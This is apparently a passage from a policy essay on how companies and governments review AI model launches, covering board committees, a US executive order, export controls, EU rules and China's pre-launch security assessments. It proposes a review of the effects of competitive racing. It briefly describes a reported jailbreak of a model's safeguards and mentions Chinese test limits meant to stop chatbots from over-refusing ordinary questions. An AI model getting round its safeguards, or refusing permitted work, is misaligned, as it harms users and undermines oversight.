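OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and made it an independent committee of the board that September. Peters, a reporter at The Verge, wrote that the committee had the authority to delay model launches over safety concerns and that company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University.

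Kolter has described a broad remit for the committee, from AI that could help design weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm their users' mental health, according to UNB. Both hazards come from the models themselves. The committee could perhaps also treat a race as a safety concern, since hurried rivals may release dangerous products, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

The committee gained firmer support in October 2025, when OpenAI made its business a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and about a quarter of the shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments, which OpenAI and California recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

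These terms require the company to put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. The committee can halt new AI systems it finds dangerous. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Kolter attends the company's board meetings and receives "all director information regarding safety and security". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, had to have no seat on the company's board.

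Kolter's right to information addresses much of Toner's complaint, though managers could still decide that a research preview raised no safety issues. The attorneys general must receive advance notice of significant governance changes, but this does not give them the power to approve or stop a launch.

There is no public case of the committee stopping a release. OpenAI has delayed models, but in the published explanations those decisions are attributed to other people. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed work on Astra in August 2026 after internal tests could not rule out critical abilities in cyberattacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra did reach the critical level and released it on 3 September with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Later that month it held back the next version, GPT-6.1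 Astra, because its researchers had concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Kolter's committee may have influenced these decisions in private. Managers may also prepare more carefully if they know they must brief an outside professor, so a committee can be useful without blocking anything. But outsiders could not tell such a committee from one that approves everything.

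### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In September 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic designed the trust to choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority.

The trustees cannot veto a launch. They can choose directors who would overrule or replace a reckless chief executive, but that is a slow way to stop an imminent launch. Those directors could object on wider grounds than OpenAI's committee, because Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, and a director could reasonably see a race as a threat to that. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust is not publicly known to have stopped a launch, and Anthropic held back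 the first Claude before it had announced the trust.

### Whose gains directors count

In the earlier example with two companies and a market worth 10, a company that released early while its rival waited gained 1 and caused 6 in harm to outsiders. The directors of an ordinary company would approve that release because the shareholders gain. Directors may consider outsiders, but broadly only where doing so also serves the shareholders in the end.

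Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and its stated public benefit. In the example, they would wait if they gave outsiders' losses more than a sixth of the weight they gave the company's gains. That is a modest weight, but the law doesn't set one, and courts largely defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A school that ChatGPT disrupted could not sue on this ground. Public benefit status therefore does more to protect directors who want to delay a release than to make other directors delay one.

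The OpenAI Foundation's stake in the business is worth $200 billion, according to Microsoft's lawyer. If a cautious decision cut that value by 5%, the foundation would have $10 billion less to spend on its charitable work. A nonprofit has no owners, as Schizer told the jury, which should make restraint easier for its directors. But they may find it harder to turn down money for good causes than money for investors.

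The foundation's independence is also limited. Altman runs both the foundation and the company it oversees. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he could fire himself, Altman eventually replied, "I have no present intent of doing so." He also testified that he had agreed to return in 2023 only if OpenAI appointed a new board that "would work with me".

Toner and McCauley concluded from their time on the board that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", as Hetzner quotes them. They had lost a bitter fight with Altman, so they were hardly impartial. But the directors who replaced them, while rejecting their account of events at the company, agreed that AI needs effective regulation, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

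A board can also push a company to go faster. Larry Page and Sergey Brin were directors of Alphabet when they met Google's executives in December 2022 to discuss how to respond to ChatGPT. If Bard had needed the board's approval, the directors might have asked why it was taking so long.

### Whether directors would have foreseen the reaction

If OpenAI's directors had received a paper on the launch in mid-November 2022, it would have described a free chat window for a model that programmers had been using for months, and the highest forecast would have been about 100,000 users in the first week. If they had seen a 5% chance of a success large enough to make rivals hurry, the expected harm to outsiders in the example would have been 0.3, against a gain of 1. Even directors who counted that harm in full would have approved the launch unless they thought the chance was above about 17%.

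The directors did have other evidence. Some executives wanted to launch quickly because they feared a rival would go first, and a director who asked about the launch date might have learned this. Long before they had a product, OpenAI's founders had also worried about provoking a race. Zilis, who advised them in 2017 and 2018, testified that they often discussed how to avoid igniting "race conditions" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*). Someone who remembered those discussions could have asked what Google would do if the preview succeeded.

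The most likely result would have been approval with conditions. Directors could have let OpenAI admit 100,000 users and required it to ask again before admitting more. The staff would have expected this cap to have almost no effect, since even their highest forecast for the first week did not exceed it. ChatGPT would have reached the cap within days, and the directors would then have had much better information for deciding whether to raise it. Google would still have learned of the demand, since a long waiting list would have revealed nearly as much as a million users did. But its managers might have felt less pressure while most of the public still couldn't use the product.

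### Delay and blurred responsibility

A product that is ready at a random time would wait six or seven weeks on average for a decision from a board that meets every three months. A special meeting could cut that to a week, but directors cannot hold one for every release. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 less than a month apart, and at that pace part-time directors would soon be approving papers they had barely read. The list of launches that need board approval would have to be short, and users would still go without a good product during each delay.

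Advance notice also increases the risk of leaks. Zilis worked for Musk's companies while she sat on OpenAI's board, and OpenAI's lawyers portrayed her at the trial as his ally. She said she did not, as a director, discuss her OpenAI work with him. A sensible rule would keep directors with ties to a competitor out of decisions about launches, but in a small industry that could exclude some of the people who understand the subject best.

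Approval can also make it harder to say who was responsible. After a bad launch, executives can say that the board agreed, and directors can reply that they relied on the executives' paper. Google had a similar problem with Bard, when reviewers described the risks and senior leaders made the decision. Minutes would help if they recorded who recommended the launch, how they expected rivals to react and which directors disagreed, although companies may avoid writing this down if a court could later read it.

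A board's decision also binds only its own company. OpenAI's directors might have influenced Microsoft's Bing chatbot, since it used an OpenAI model, but they could not have made Google, Meta or Anthropic wait.

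## Review by governments

A government, unlike a company's board, can make every competitor in its market wait. Officials in the United States, the European Union and China now review some AI products, but they differ in what triggers a review and what powers they have. The United States has two rows in the table because one of its policies relies on cooperation and the other on compulsion.

| System | Trigger | Evidence | Power | Harm considered |
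|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Executive Order 14409 | A developer volunteers a model that may be very good at cyberattacks | Classified benchmarks and early access to the model | None to block a release | Cyberattacks |
| US: export controls | Officials decide that foreign access to a model threatens national security | Whatever officials have, published or not | Requiring a licence, with immediate effect | Threats to national security |
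| EU: Digital Services Act | A very large platform or search engine plans a feature likely to have a critical impact on its risks | The company's own assessment, later audited | Interim measures, and fines of up to 6% of turnover | Harm to rights, elections, public security, health and minors, and illegal content |
| EU: AI Act | A developer trains one of the most capable general-purpose models | The developer's own tests and report | Fines, and restriction or recall of a model | Large-scale harm from a model's capabilities |
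| China: measures of 2023 | A company offers the public a service that can shape opinion | The company's security assessment and officials' checks | Keeping the service closed to the public | Political dissent, instability, discrimination and commercial abuses, among others |

### The American order on cyber capability

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyberattack capabilities. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified set of benchmarks and a voluntary framework for working with developers.

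A developer starts the process by asking whether the government's rules cover its model. Officials measure the model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic intelligence, decides whether those capabilities exceed a threshold. If they do, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The process is meant to let organisations such as hospitals, banks and utilities strengthen their defences before attackers get an equally capable model.

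Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. If the partners had the model to themselves for two weeks, the public release could come 44 days after the government first saw it. News reports often describe the 30 days as ending with the public release, as *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) does.

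Trump stated that this part of the order does not authorize officials to require a licence for new models, so developers face no formal veto. He also stated that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so developers can't use it to demand a decision by a certain date, and members of the public can't use it to make officials test a model.

The original ChatGPT would almost certainly not have been covered by the order, because the malware it could write was far from advanced cyber capability. The number of users is not part of the test, so a future chatbot could attract 100 million people in two months and still need no review if it was poor at breaking into computers. Even when a model exceeds the threshold, officials examine whether it would help attackers, and the order gives them no reason to consider whether its launch would make other developers rush.

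There is a good case for keeping the test this narrow. The NSA knows a lot about cyberattacks, and its staff can have a model attack a test network and count the break-ins, but they have no comparable way to measure how a competitor will react.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his government stopped two models without using the framework. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control directive reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users'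 nationality in real time.

Export controls usually restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad, but American officials can also treat it as an export when someone gives a foreigner access to a technology inside the United States. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

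The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak* for Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. This had revealed a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

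OpenAI had made a similar comparison before launching ChatGPT. The argument is sound if the government had no evidence beyond the demonstration Anthropic saw. But this account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, and officials did not publish their own. Fable 5 also used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with more safeguards, so officials could reasonably have feared that a small gap in those safeguards would lead to a larger one. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a jailbreak that defeats a model's safeguards very broadly, although thousands of hours of testing had not produced one for Fable 5.

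The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day. In a letter cited by DW, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models. The licence requirement, which had lasted 18 days, did not contradict Trump's order in law, because he had ruled out only a licence based on that part of the order, and export controls rest on separate legislation.

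Anthropic had no obvious way to appeal. American export-control law exempts such decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging a government agency in court, and the company would have had to rebut evidence it had not seen. It said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

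Anthropic's request for a law that would let officials ban its own products is a signal of some value, but a weaker one than it would usually be. Anthropic had just lost two products to a process with no visible rules, and almost any statute would have been an improvement. Such a law would also do little about ecosystem effects. If officials could block a release only on technical facts, they could not block one because they expected Google to rush out a competitor.

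### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI came under milder pressure the same month. On 24 June Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, traces the request to two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. She says this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

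OpenAI complied and began a limited preview on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so it stayed below OpenAI's Critical threshold. The company said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including the people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had announced a plan to evaluate new models but had no settled process at the time. Officials cleared the wider release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, and the company set it for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

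OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had seen the government shut down a competitor's best models twelve days before Altman spoke to his staff. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the American approach a "soft compliance system". In her view, a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. The two cases in June fit that description well, but two cases in one month are limited evidence.

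The interventions could also change which companies won customers. People who lost access to Fable 5 could switch to OpenAI or Google, and some may not have switched back. In the earlier example with two companies, a government that delays only one of them gives the other 80% of the market. Officials also delayed GPT-5.6, which reduced any such advantage for OpenAI, although nothing suggests that they intended this.

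### A framework few people have read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed this two days later without describing the contents. The White House also would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

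On 4 August officials discussed the framework with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. 高 wrote that only the companies at the meeting learned the details, and that it was still unclear whether the text was final. Officials told the companies that for the time being the voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption.

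This exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. A check before release matters more for open models, because no developer can recall copies that people have downloaded, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours. The exemption makes more sense as a way to protect competition. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued that open models help defenders, and that early restrictions would leave the market to a few developers of closed models.

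More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy favours the largest laboratories, since the government had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. The complaint is convincing, because a developer that knows the rules can plan a launch around the review, while one that doesn't may announce a date and then learn that officials want a month with the model. Open-source developers are less affected while their exemption lasts, so the burden falls mainly on small companies with closed models.

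Some secrecy is reasonable. If the tasks in a cyber benchmark were public, a developer could train a model to hide its ability on them, and attackers might learn from them too. But Trump's order called only for the benchmarking process to be classified. Officials could publish the time limits, the names of the people who decide and how to contest a decision without revealing any test questions. Five Democratic senators made a similar demand before the August meeting, asking what standards the White House used to evaluate models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. They also wanted Congress to write the rules into law.

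The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. It was unclear which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The latter matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

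By then the government had added a second voluntary agreement. On 29 September six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan for internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

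The plan had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. They also said they would aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is again a hazard of the models themselves. The announcement gave no sign that the government had published the framework from August.

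### Europe's duty to assess risks before launch

European law comes closer to covering ecosystem effects. The European Union's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires their operators to assess "systemic risks" every year and before deploying any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider the spread of illegal content and the effects on fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public security, health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

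A company writes this assessment itself and does not need permission to launch. Outside auditors check its compliance each year. The Commission can demand the assessment, order interim measures in urgent cases and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. In 2025, Zalando, an online clothing shop, lost a challenge to its designation, while Meta and TikTok won a challenge to how the Commission had set their supervisory fees.

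The Commission applied the duty to assess a feature in advance after TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain in spring 2024. People could earn points on the app by watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed whether the rewards programme would be addictive, especially for children. It opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the programme, and TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. In August, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently.

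The Commission objected to what the rewards might do to people's habits, and its complaint would have been the same if every video had been harmless. A review can therefore cover a product's effects on habits as well as its content. However, the Commission acted only after TikTok had launched the programme, and TikTok itself was supposed to provide the early warning.

Another case involves Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into the social network X. In January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks. This was more than two years after xAI first released Grok. Part of the investigation is about whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk assessment before deploying Grok's features. A duty to assess risks beforehand does little to prevent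 harm if the regulator checks whether a company has met it only after the harm has happened.

These rules would have applied very unequally to the competitors of 2023. The Commission designated Google's search engine and Microsoft's Bing among the first services in April 2023, and their duties began that August. From then on, either company would have had to assess a chatbot before adding it to search if the change was likely to be critical. In 2024 the Commission demanded information from Microsoft about false answers and deepfakes from Bing's generative AI. OpenAI had no designated service, and a new service has too few users at launch to be designated.

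A newcomer also stays outside the rules for some time after it succeeds. Companies publish their user numbers every six months, averaged over the previous six months, and a newly designated service has four months before the duties apply. Even an instant success could therefore operate for most of a year without having to make an assessment. This spares small companies a heavy burden, but it also means that large companies responding to a surprising launch have to make an assessment while the newcomer does not.

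The original ChatGPT might not have qualified at any size. It couldn't search the web, so it was not a search engine, and its private conversations fit poorly with the Act's definition of an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public. OpenAI later added search, and reported that the feature averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million in the six months to September, well over the threshold. The Commission then began assessing whether to designate ChatGPT. One difficulty is deciding whether a designation should cover only search or the whole chatbot, since most of what people ask ChatGPT to do has little to do with finding web pages.

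The EU's AI Act regulates the models themselves. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, names four such risks that developers must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
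- harmful manipulation of people

Developers who sign the code promise to look for other risks too, including risks to "society as a whole", and the code gives concentration of power as one example. They must also report on their assessment to the EU's AI Office around the time of launch. Releases do not need the Office's approval, though the Commission can restrict or recall a model.

A developer could use the wider category to examine a race between companies, but the code contains no instruction to estimate how competitors will respond. The AI Act also ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities", which ChatGPT did not have when it launched. GPT-3.5, the model behind it, was probably below the training threshold as well. The Act would therefore have put GPT-4 under closer review than the original ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT's launch made other companies hurry.

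### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy was the first Western country to act against ChatGPT, and it used privacy law. On 30 March 2023, four months after the launch, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for collecting large amounts of personal data to train its models, had not told people how it used their data, and did not check users' ages. It also noted that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy.

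OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after publishing more information about its use of data, giving people a way to object to it and adding an age check. The authority had forced these improvements in about four weeks, without any power to review the product before its release. It fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company said it would appeal.

Acting after release lets officials examine what a product really does, and it works well for problems like a missing privacy notice, which a company can add at any time. It would have been too late to address the effect on competitors, who had already released their own chatbots by the time of the order. Suspending ChatGPT in one country did not slow them down.

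### China's security assessments

Of the systems in the table, only China's would clearly have required a review of a chatbot like ChatGPT before its public launch. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, requires a security assessment and an official filing for any service offered to the public that can shape opinion or mobilize society. The test is the service's possible influence, so even a mediocre public chatbot needs a review, but a company can use a much stronger model internally without one.

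In practice, officials must accept a company's filing before it can open the service to the public. The company tests its own model and submits the results, and the authorities can run their own tests. A technical standard issued in 2024 describes what the company must show. For example, it must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of ordinary ones. The limit on refusing ordinary questions stops a developer from passing the test with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

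The standard lists 31 risks, which show what the state counts as harm to society. Eight concern "core socialist values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, damaging the country's image and undermining national unity. Others, such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and false information, would be familiar to any Western reviewer. The measures also prohibit companies from using their advantages in algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition. But that rule covers companies that abuse their position, so a company does not break it by launching a good product that frightens competitors into hurrying.

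Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, five and a half months after introducing it by invitation. The review can't explain the whole delay, because the government did not publish a draft of the measures until April and Baidu improved the underlying model in the meantime. The delay also hurt Baidu less than it would have hurt an American company, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China.

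Baichuan, SenseTime and Zhipu AI opened their chatbots to the public on the same day as Baidu. When officials approve several competitors together, no company can gain much by finishing before the others. There is no evidence that the Chinese government intended this effect, and the companies kept competing. By the end of 2024, companies had filed 302 generative AI services with the national regulator, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have since released models that put pressure on American developers. A review before launch can decide who enters the market and when, but companies will still race to build the next model.

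Competition also influenced the regulators. The draft measures covered research and development as well as public services, and required companies to ensure that generated content was true and accurate. The final version exempted products not offered to the public and softened the accuracy requirement. It also required officials to give equal weight to development and security. The government probably did not want to hold its own companies back while American ones were moving fast.

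The most serious objection to the Chinese system is that it serves political control of speech. When asked about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Ernie Bot declines to discuss it or changes the subject. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have passed but not its reasons for holding others back, and a company has little chance of overturning such a decision in court.

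A law could copy the Chinese trigger without the rules on content. It could require a review of any product likely to reach tens of millions of people, and leave what the product says to the company and the ordinary courts. But officials who can delay a popular chatbot can also ask for changes to its answers in exchange for quick approval, and the public might never hear of it. Democratic governments can be tempted to do this too. When Lutnick announced that Fable 5 could return, he said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported. He may have meant only its resistance to hackers, but without published criteria, outsiders could not check.

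## What a review of competitive and societal effects would involve

No company or government is known to review whether a launch may cause rivals to rush, but such a review could borrow each of its parts from elsewhere. Competition authorities forecast how companies will behave after a merger. A panel at Stanford University questions researchers about their work's effects on society before they receive grants. Two scholars have worked out how officials might approve new financial products.

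### Which launches to review

American agencies start a merger review by measuring how concentrated the market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. Since 2023 they have presumed a merger between competitors illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The previous limits were 2,500 and 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). PYMNTS's *New DOJ-FTC Merger Guidelines* gives an example in which a company with 30% of a market merges with one that has 2%, while six others hold 20, 15, 15, 6, 6 and 6%. The merger raises the index by 32² − 30² − 2², or 120, to 1,982, so the presumption applies, though the companies can still argue that their merger would do no harm.

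The formula is crude, but it lets companies work out in advance whether they will face close scrutiny. There is no equivalent formula for a product launch. ChatGPT had no market share before its release, and a threshold based on expected users would have missed it. A threshold based on actual users would work better. For example, a developer might have to submit to a review once a new product passed a million users. Reviewers would then spend no time on products that flopped, but they would begin reviewing a successful one only after rivals had already noticed it.

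A rule could catch such a product earlier by looking at who gets access and how. *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (Weyl and Posner, 2012) proposed that inventors of financial products should need approval from an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. The agency could approve a product for some uses only, and the inventor would have to apply again for others. Under a similar rule, OpenAI might have had approval to offer GPT-3.5 to programmers through an API, but it would have needed new approval to offer the public a free chat window with ChatGPT, even though the model was old.

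This rule would overwhelm any reviewer if it applied to every app built on a language model. It could instead be limited to the first time a frontier developer offers the general public a new kind of product, which would probably mean a few launches a year. That would miss some important launches, such as DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed investors mainly because it was cheap.

### What the developer submits

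Institutional review boards at American universities protect people who take part in research. Under federal rules, these boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". They may, however, count the importance of that knowledge as a benefit, according to the parallel text in J. J. Keller's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*.

A good argument for the exclusion is that it keeps boards from stopping a study because their members dislike the policies its findings might lead to. The rule's own example of a long-range effect is an effect on public policy, and a board that could weigh such effects could do this. A launch reviewer with a vague duty to protect society could abuse that duty in the same way.

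But the exclusion leaves a gap, because much AI research has no human subjects and could still harm people later. Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill that gap. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. Researchers who apply to one of the university's AI funding programmes attach a statement of a page or more. It must name the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, then set out principles for reducing those risks and the design decisions that follow from those principles. After the programme chooses the projects it wants to fund, at least two professors from different fields read each one, score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The full panel discusses the most worrying projects, and some researchers have to reply or change their plans before they get any money.

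In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six large and 35 small. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones to respond further, and eventually supported every project. Of the researchers who answered a survey about the small grants, 58% said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. These results are encouraging, but Bernstein and colleagues had no measure of what the researchers would have done without the review, and researchers on a third of the small projects didn't answer the survey. By November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024).

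One of the large projects was an AI tutor. The panel asked whether schools might use it to replace teachers, and the researchers agreed to design it assuming a teacher would be in the room. So a review can find an effect on an institution and get a concrete change. There is much less evidence on competition. Stanford's form asks researchers to imagine that "a company outside of your control decides to replicate" their work. But the risks the panel finds most often are bias, deliberate misuse and worsening inequality, and Stanford HAI does not list a race between developers among the common risks.

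Developers also have a reason to play down problems. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) says that grant applicants similarly have little incentive to mention negative effects, because the funding criteria it examined ask mostly about public benefit. Stanford's early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the panel required them to say what they would do about it.

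A launch statement could include a range of user forecasts and a plan for handling ten times the highest forecast. The developer would list the rivals with similar unreleased products, say how each might respond, and name the institutions that would need to adapt. The developer would also hand over the messages in which executives discussed the launch date. Merger agencies already look at business planning documents, as Locke Lord's *The Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department Release Final 2023 Merger Guidelines* notes. OpenAI's messages might have shown that some executives feared a rival would launch first, which its staff's modest forecasts would not have revealed.

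### Who judges, and by what standard

Stanford's panel has influence because researchers need the money, although the funding programme makes the final decision. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could tie a similar review to its allocation of staff. For a launch, the obvious resource to tie it to would be the computing power needed to serve the public. A panel of outside experts could advise a company's directors in this way without any new law.

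Such a panel would know little about other companies' plans. Employees of rival developers would know more, but they could use what they learned to speed up their own products. Locke Lord points out that merger agencies already worry about deals that let a company see competitors' sensitive information. A public agency could collect plans from several developers and keep them confidential, so it would be the best judge of competitive effects. University researchers and teachers would probably be better judges of how a chatbot would affect homework.

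The judges would need a way to exclude remote possibilities. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by a committee that advises the American health secretary, recommends that research boards consider risks to people outside a study, within limits. It suggests asking how probable, large and foreseeable a harm is, and how directly the research would cause it. Students handing in ChatGPT's essays would have counted as a probable, foreseeable and direct harm, but not a large one. Google lowering its standards was harder to foresee and depended on decisions by Google's managers, but the harm could be much larger. A dangerous model that a start-up might build years later with money from excited investors would be too remote to count.

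A review of competitive effects could borrow its method from merger control. According to Business Law Today's *Progression and Retrogression in Antitrust Scrutiny under the Merger Guidelines*, the American guidelines of the 1980s already directed officials to assess a merger's likely effects on competitive behaviour, and then to consider mitigating factors such as how easily new companies could enter the market. Officials thus routinely make forecasts about rivals, and companies can challenge those forecasts in court.

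The aim is nearly the reverse, however. Merger officials worry that companies will compete too little, while a launch reviewer would worry that they will compete too hard. If "it will alarm competitors" were enough to block a launch, the reviewer would end up blocking the best products and protecting companies with worse ones. The standard must therefore count only the net harm of rivals' hurried releases. In symbols, the expected outside harm is

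H = Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ) × hᵢ,

where pᵢ is the chance that rival i releases early if the developer waits, pᵢ′ is the chance if the developer launches, and hᵢ is the harm that an early release by that rival would do to outsiders, after subtracting its benefits to them. The symbol Σ means adding up the results for all the rivals.

A rival that would have released early anyway adds nothing to H. If a rival can hurry without skimping on tests, hᵢ may be negative, in which case its haste is a reason to allow the launch. Anthropic's release of Claude in March 2023 may have been such a case. In principle, the formula resolves the objection, but a reviewer could still overestimate hᵢ out of caution, so the law should require the reviewer to prove the harm before stopping a launch.

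Weyl and Posner chose a narrower test for financial products, based on whether people would use a product more to insure against risks they already face or to gamble. They wanted mainly to protect the people who buy such products, and they note that merger control is more concerned with effects on others. A review of ecosystem effects is closer to merger control in this respect, and it requires more forecasting.

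Truth on the Market's *Potential Problems with an FDA Model for Regulating Financial Products* (2012) objected that officials would be too cautious, because the press and Congress would blame them for approving a harmful product but rarely for refusing a useful one. It also noted that Massachusetts regulators banned sales of Apple's shares during the company's initial public offering because they thought the price was too high. Weyl and Posner replied that financial harms are less vivid than birth defects, so officials would feel less pressure, and that the world can manage without many new financial products. The second reply is weak when applied to AI, because a mistaken refusal of ChatGPT would have deprived millions of people of a tool they found useful, and few of them would have been aware of the loss.

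### Staged release, notice and delay

Existing ethics reviews rarely block projects or papers. Stanford's panel supported all of its first 41 projects. In 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted several papers on conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). A launch review would probably also work mostly by setting conditions.

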